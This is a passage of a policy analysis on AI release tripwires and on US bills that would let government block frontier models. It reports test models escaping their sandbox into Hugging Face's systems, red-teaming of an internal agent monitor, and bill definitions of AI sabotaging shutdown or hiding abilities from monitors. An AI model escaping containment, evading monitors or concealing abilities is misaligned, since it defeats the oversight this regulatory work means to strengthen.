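Without a deadline, a slow or understaffed evaluator can block a harmless model indefinitely, but if the deadline is very short, the developer may get a clean report because nobody had time to find the problem. If the release goes ahead by default when the deadline passes, the developer gains from answering questions slowly, but if the release has to wait, the regulator has less reason to hurry.

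Starting the clock only when the evaluator has full access would remove the developer's reason to stall. Charging developers a fee could pay for enough evaluators. The 30 days in Trump's executive order would be enough for METR's usual tests but perhaps not for a long study with human participants. A regulator could run those studies in advance on earlier models and use the 30 days to check what had changed.

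### Matching the response to the danger

A bad result does not have to block a release. The possible responses differ in how much harm a false alarm causes and in what they fail to prevent.

| Response | Best suited to | Cost of a false alarm | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | A result close to the trigger | Evaluators' time and some delay | Misuse while the tests continue |
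| Tighter security | A model that attackers would want to steal | Engineering work and slower research | Misuse by ordinary customers |
| Restricted access | An ability that also helps defenders | Most customers have to wait | Misuse or leaks by approved users |
| Block on release | An ability that current safeguards can't contain | The public loses the model's benefits for a time | Use inside the company |
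| Stop to training | A model that is dangerous even to its developer | Months of lost progress | Existing copies and rivals' models |

Restricted access is a fairly good way to handle hacking ability. Mozilla could use Mythos to repair Firefox while most potential attackers had no access to it, whereas a complete block would have kept it from both. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that current safety frameworks specify what developers must do as models improve but give little guidance on who should get the dangerous abilities. It proposes using the frameworks' thresholds to assign levels of access too.

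Belfield would phase in stronger regulatory powers. Developers would begin by notifying the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments and meet stricter security standards. Regulators might eventually decide whether to approve releases, and perhaps training runs. A company that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips, which might be a stronger threat than a fine.

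Someone has to be able to carry out any response the tripwire calls for. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned article on a trade site, recommends testing the emergency shutdown procedure and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown. A regulator could require Larkspur's developer to practise the shutdown once a year and report how long it took.

### Use inside the company

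A rule on public release would not cover a model used only internally. Suppose Larkspur's developer postpones the launch for four months, as the rule requires, but gives the model to 500 of its engineers with access to the company's network. An employee could still misuse Larkspur, a thief could steal it, or the model could attack another company's systems during a task. METR raised this problem in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

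AI companies now use their own models heavily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and that three of them had finished training between July and October. OpenAI says its median researcher's use of coding agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

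A rule could require a test before a model gets access to the developer's code, network or research systems, with an exception for a small, isolated group of testers. This would be more workable than requiring a regulator to approve every experimental version of a model, which would involve it in research nearly every day. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well. OpenAI supports a milder measure, a legal duty for AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

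### Ending or changing a limit

If a limit doesn't state when it ends, the developer has to negotiate privately with the officials who imposed it. But a stated condition for lifting it can also be impossible to meet. Karnofsky suggests approving safeguards only if a dedicated team fails to get dangerous advice out of the model. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a team with unlimited time would probably never approve any. A usable condition would specify how many hours the team gets and what skills it must have.

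A developer also needs a way to challenge a mistake. If an appeal suspended the limit, the developer could appeal and release the model the same day. But if the limit stayed in force while a court took two years to decide, a successful appeal would come too late. A small expert panel that had to decide within weeks would avoid both problems, and the developer could still go to court afterward. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors before an auditor finishes its report, which should prevent some appeals.

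The numbers will need revision because models and tests change quickly. Anthropic reworded its research threshold as its models approached it, which shows the danger of making revision too easy. A regulator could review the numbers twice a year and apply any looser ones only to models not yet submitted. Individual findings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to specify the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse automatically if an important condition changes. A clean report on Larkspur might lapse when the developer gives it new hacking tools.

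### A model clause

A short clause on hacking ability could combine these parts as follows.

> This clause covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model the regulator names in a published notice. The developer must submit a covered model for testing before releasing it or connecting it to the company's own systems, and every three months afterward. The regulator chooses the evaluator, and the developer must provide a version without safeguards. The evaluator must report within 30 days of getting full access. If it does not, the release waits for up to 30 more days. If the evaluator's best estimate is 56 units or more, the developer must not release the model or expand its use. This hold ends when two independent teams have each spent 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards and failed, or when the regulator lifts it and publishes its reasons. The developer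 may appeal to an expert panel, which must decide within 21 days. The hold stays in force during the appeal. The regulator must review the numbers in this clause twice a year.

Suppose Larkspur scores 54, just below the trigger. The clause allows the release, but the score is uncertain. If the 95% range extends a factor of 2.3 in either direction, there is about a 47% chance that Larkspur's true ability is above 56 and a 7% chance that it is above 100. Letting the developer request retests would not help much, since it could keep trying until it got a low score.

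A second threshold at 24, with monthly tests above it, would work better. At METR's rate of growth, updates and better tools would bring Larkspur from 54 to about 65 within a month. The next test would probably trigger a hold, two months earlier than under the original clause. This fix works only for a hosted model. If the developer had published the weights at 54, outsiders could keep improving their copies and nobody could put those copies on hold. An open-weight release therefore needs a much larger margin.

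Suppose Larkspur scores 60, but a foreign rival has already published an open-weight model with the same score. The clause still blocks Larkspur, although criminals can download the rival's model and remove its safeguards. The hold would do little to protect water utilities and might deprive them of a useful defensive tool. The regulator can lift the hold under paragraph 5, but the clause doesn't require the regulator to consider the rival's model.

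An exception for equally capable open models would fix this, but it needs limits. If any similar model qualified a developer for the exception, one careless release could free every other developer from the rule. The regulator should therefore run the same test on both models and confirm that the open one is cheap enough for criminals to use. It could then lift the block on release while keeping the duties on testing and security. It could also require a developer that goes ahead to warn the authorities and call for government action, a condition that Painter recalls from METR's original escape clause.

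Finally, suppose the evaluator's software breaks down and the evaluator has no result for Larkspur after 30 days. The release waits another 30 days, which would cost the developer about $12.5 million if a four-month delay costs $50 million. If there is still no result on day 61, the clause lets the developer release an untested model to everyone. Extending the wait indefinitely would be just as bad, because the regulator could then block any model by failing to test it.

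A better default would allow a limited release on day 61 to approved customers, with safeguards on, while the evaluator finished. An open-weight model could not be released this way, so it would have to wait until the evaluator reported or the appeal panel ruled that the delay was unreasonable. The evaluator should also report serious findings as soon as it has them. Showing that Larkspur can complete a dangerous attack might take two days, even if a reliable estimate of its overall ability takes two months.

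## Bills before the US Congress that would let government block a model

Several bills proposed in Congress would explicitly empower federal officials to block an AI model. They differ mainly in the evidence officials would need before doing so. One would require approval before every release. Another would let officials act on evidence of a coming catastrophe, and a third would let them act only after a model had caused problems outside a test. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

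### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any such model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

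The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

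Because this definition covers risk rather than harm, a test result could be enough for an order. If a licensed independent verification organisation (a private auditor) found that Larkspur posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an order but would not have to, and could also act without hearing from a verifier. Even with seven successful attacks in twenty, the Secretary would still have to judge how many people one attack on a water utility could hurt, and how soon.

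An order would come in two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it by making new findings. One provisional order and one final order could hold Larkspur back for 135 days, slightly longer than the four months needed for its repairs.

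A developer that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so the fines could match the $50 million cost of Larkspur's delay in five days. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are far more likely to deter a large company than California's.

The bill is weaker at producing findings. It doesn't require a test before each release. Verifiers would assess a company's safety framework and practices and report at least every six months, so Larkspur could come out between reports. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a verifier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves release decisions with developers, and expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. The emergency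 power has no such delay, so for the first few years the Secretary could block a model but might have few outside findings to base that decision on.

A second gap is that the Secretary could issue a final order without a technical assessment by the government's own testers if the department had published no relevant test methods. The Secretary would have to apply any such methods before issuing the order, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.

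The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to fixed technical standards. Verifiers can replace a test when newer models make it obsolete, but two verifiers could judge the same model differently.

Trahan announced a revision on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. A week after the announcement, Trahan had published a summary but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that he had hoped for a hearing on the original in November and a floor vote in December.

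### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

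If nobody has tested Larkspur properly, its release goes ahead under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary has little basis for an order, but is delayed under a licensing regime.

The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would let a developer release a model if the National Security Agency had not finished reviewing it within 30 days. If a proper study of Larkspur took 60 days, the developer could release it on day 31, with the study only half finished.

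The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November and have since circulated a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, testing models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

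The evaluators would also test models before internal use, so Larkspur's developer could not give the model to its own engineers while the launch was on hold.

It would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

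Suppose a company's limit was one doubling of task length a year. At the rate METR measured in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, the company would reach its limit before the end of April and have to hold its models there for the remaining 8.4 months. People would constantly argue about the measurement, since METR's estimates for a single model can be off by a factor of two. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, though a company could still make faster progress by finding better methods.

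The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would not start for 18 months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, from up to 27 hours to about 860 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. The trend may not last that long, but standards written for today's models would probably still need revising before they took effect.

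### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to block a model. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down.

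DHS could order such steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes cases where an AI system sabotages a shutdown, conceals an ability or action from monitors, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. But the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

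An evaluation result therefore could not trigger an order. Even if Larkspur broke into the simulated utility in all twenty attempts and hid its abilities from the testers, DHS would have to wait for an incident outside the test. Test evidence has a smaller role in the rules DHS would write. DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a system when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. Such a rule would make companies prepare to act, but the government's power to give an order would still depend on an incident.

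The exclusion is defensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company would run fewer hard tests if each failure could shut down its product. But DHS would get its power late, as bank supervisors do when they rely on capital ratios.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running a cyber evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with safeguards deliberately switched off. While looking for answers to the benchmark, the models got out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another company,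 Modal.

The breach brought the bill publicity but did not shape its text, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The breach also helped other bills. The FRONTIER Act came out the same day, and Erin Houchin, one of its Republican co-sponsors, cited the models' escape as the kind of incident that should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

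Tom's Hardware pointed out that another breach like the one at Hugging Face would not appear to activate the Kill Switch Act's emergency power, because it began in a structured test, which the bill excludes. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI described the incident as part of an internal evaluation. The sponsors could remove the doubt by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

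A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the order would stand. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### What the companies propose

Dario Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. The plan would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

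His plan resembles the SAFE AI Act more than the other bills, but the power to block training would apply earlier than a power to block release. The waiting period would apply to every much stronger model, whether or not anyone had found a danger, so a model like Larkspur would have to wait even if an evaluator missed its hacking ability. People would still have to agree on what "much stronger" means, and Anthropic's trouble with its own research threshold suggests that they would argue about it most when a model was close to the cutoff.

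OpenAI's policy blueprint proposed a milder measure, a mandatory government review that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the review would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harm to enforce its other duties, but presents that liability as a single principle without a workable standard. If the reviewers found that Larkspur could break into water utilities, the developer could still release it, and would pay only if an attack followed and a victim could prove Larkspur's part in it.

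The institute also questioned the plan to create a market of private assessors from scratch. It thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent. This argument supports the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over the verifiers in the other two bills.

### The bills compared

| Proposal | Result that counts | Who finds it | What government could stop | Latest status |
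|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, sometimes after a verifier's warning | Development, release or internal use, for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods | July text in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (17 September); Trahan's revision announced 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Failure to win approval | The regulator, using private verifiers | Release | Announced 3 December |
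| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators inside the company; the Commerce Secretary decides | Release, with further limits on internal use and the pace of development | Discussion draft (4 December) |
| American AI Security Act | The outcome of a 30-day review | The National Security Agency | Release during the review; the developer may proceed if the government is late | Not law |
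| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | DHS | Operation of the system and access to it | House Homeland Security Committee (26 November) |

Other proposals are vaguer or broader. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By October they seemed far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and use what it learned to draft a plan for standards and licensing. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require federal approval of high-risk systems and make every AI company obtain a charter (Broadband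 Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats could need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

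Some Republicans might agree. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", but a law requiring a license for every release would go much further.

### Leaving companies to police themselves

The White House objects to mandatory rules in principle. Trump told the companies that signed his September accord that they would police each other. Two weeks earlier, after several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson objected more mildly, saying that Congress should not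 rush.

The White House has set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors under the accord. An auditor who found Larkspur's hacking ability in January could warn the company's board months before any new law took effect.

Rep. Sara Jacobs replied that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She pointed out that companies were writing their own rules while their models escaped from tests and hacked other companies. The history of Responsible Care supports her, since outside auditors did not make its members' factories noticeably cleaner or safer.

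The administration's conduct in June also supports her. When officials thought Anthropic's safeguards had failed, they didn't leave the matter to Anthropic or its rivals. In response to people who think the government already has the powers it needs, Lieu argued that it had used "a blunt trade instrument" never designed for AI, and wrote that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The White House could prefer improvised orders to a standing regulator without contradicting itself, but that is different from letting companies police themselves.

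### Cost and delay

According to Cybersecurity Dive, Republicans on Capitol Hill have argued that regulation could undermine innovation. OpenAI made a related complaint about the government's review of GPT-5.6. These drawbacks are real, but they depend heavily on the type of power the government has.

Suppose American companies release 20 major models a year, and each month of delay costs $12.5 million per model, as it would for Larkspur. A licensing regime that took a month to approve each model would cost them $250 million a year. An emergency power used once a year to hold one model for four months would cost $50 million. To justify the extra $200 million, the licensing regime would have to prevent at least that much more harm a year than the emergency power. If releasing a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage on average, the licensing regime would have to stop one more dangerous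 release every five years.

That standard doesn't seem impossible for a regime that tests every model, but the calculation assumes that approval takes a month. CAISI had about $15 million this year. If Congress gave it the work without the staff to do it, approval could easily take three months, and the yearly cost would rise to $750 million. Funding therefore matters nearly as much to a licensing law as legal power. One House bill would authorise $300 million for the centre over three years, an average of $100 million a year, which is more than six times its present annual funding.

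The FRONTIER Act is cheaper because most releases would never involve an order. The Secretary could also restrict only certain users or uses, for example by making a company close Larkspur's industrial-control functions while letting it keep selling the rest. The Act's weakness is that part of the saving comes from not reviewing each model before release.

### Capture by large companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that leading companies will shape rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

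Trump expects regulation to bankrupt the leading companies, whereas Sacks expects it to protect them. Strict rules might bankrupt them and mild ones might protect them, so opponents who make both complaints should specify which rules they mean.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not require a verifier for a company that earns less than $5 billion. The regulator could raise that figure but not lower it. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would cover only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. The emergency power would still apply to a smaller developer whose model used enough computing, which makes sense because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

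Developers could still capture the verifiers even with small companies exempt, because under the July text each large developer would hire its own verifier. The regulator could revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence, or because models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But people harmed by such a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Larkspur's developer would probably still look for a verifier known to be easy to work with.

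Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a central fund would weaken that incentive, as these changes improved pollution audits in Gujarat. Using government evaluators would remove it, although officials who spend years inside one company could start to see its problems as their own. Moving them between companies regularly would help.

### Political misuse

An official who can block a model can also use the threat to get something unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress feared this would happen under the informal system that followed the June order, and a statute would not remove the temptation. All three main bills would give the power to a regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

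Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI draws the opposite conclusion from the June order. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the order is de facto licensing, which is a reason for Congress to write proper rules. Since officials already have a power they could abuse, Bullock thinks legislation that limits this power should be compared with the unlimited power they have now.

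The FRONTIER Act would limit the Secretary's power fairly well. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, state what would end it, publish it and tell Congress within three days. The Secretary would also have 14 days to answer a developer's request to end the order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says federal officials could use no other procedure to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

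Two weaknesses remain. Courts could not review a provisional order while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore keep Larkspur off the market for 45 days, costing its developer almost $19 million, although the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for restricting a model, such as fear that Chinese spies would copy it, and arguing that export law still applied. Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so a court would have had trouble deciding whether the bill covered it.

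A licensing power is easier to misuse than an emergency power because officials would have leverage over every release. They could delay Larkspur just by asking its developer for more information, without accusing the developer of anything. So a licensing law would need firm deadlines and quick appeals even more than the FRONTIER Act does.

### Foreign competition

Trump postponed his executive order on testing because he feared it would threaten America's lead over China. The same objection applies more strongly to a law that can stop a release. If American companies wait and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead without the world becoming any safer.

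That lead is only about three months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that this was the gap on 3 December between the best public closed models and the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes would use up nearly all of the lead if the wait stopped progress completely and Chinese developers kept their pace. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and companies could keep working with their older models during the wait. The real lead is also probably longer, because the strongest American models are not public.

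Blocking a release also sets developers back less in this race than blocking research. An order that kept Larkspur from the public but let its developer continue its research would delay sales more than progress. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth are harder to defend on this ground because their purpose is to slow progress. They would work much better if an agreement or a shortage of chips also restrained Chinese developers to some extent. Congress is considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and these could let American companies wait longer without falling behind.

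The objection is strongest against long or repeated delays. It is a poor reason to let a company release a model that can attack American water utilities, because China's hackers could use that model too.

### Downloadable models a few months behind

Blocking a model may be pointless if anyone can soon download another that is just as dangerous. Hoefer took this objection seriously in the debate over the June order. None of these bills could make a Chinese company withdraw an open-weight model.

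The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how much time a block can gain. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. If that held for Larkspur, a four-month block would end two or three months before a free equivalent appeared. During the block, criminals would lack the tool, and the developer could give it to utilities to find flaws in their own systems, as Mozilla used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox. If the utilities didn't use that time to fix the flaws, the block would only postpone the attacks.

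Officials would also need to decide what to do once an equivalent free model was released, and the FRONTIER Act is unclear on this. It counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", so Larkspur's developer could point to the free model and argue that Larkspur adds nothing. But the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information covers only information from sources other than AI models of this general kind. Under that wording, the free model would not excuse Larkspur. Congress should clarify the bill before a company's lawyers have to interpret it.

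American developers also publish open weights, and for these models, when the government can act matters more than how much power it has. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar channel. The Secretary's emergency order could stop a company from distributing more copies of Larkspur, and it would also cover modified versions made by anyone working with the company. It could not stop criminals from using copies they had already downloaded, so only a check before release, like those in the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, could block an open-weight model in time.
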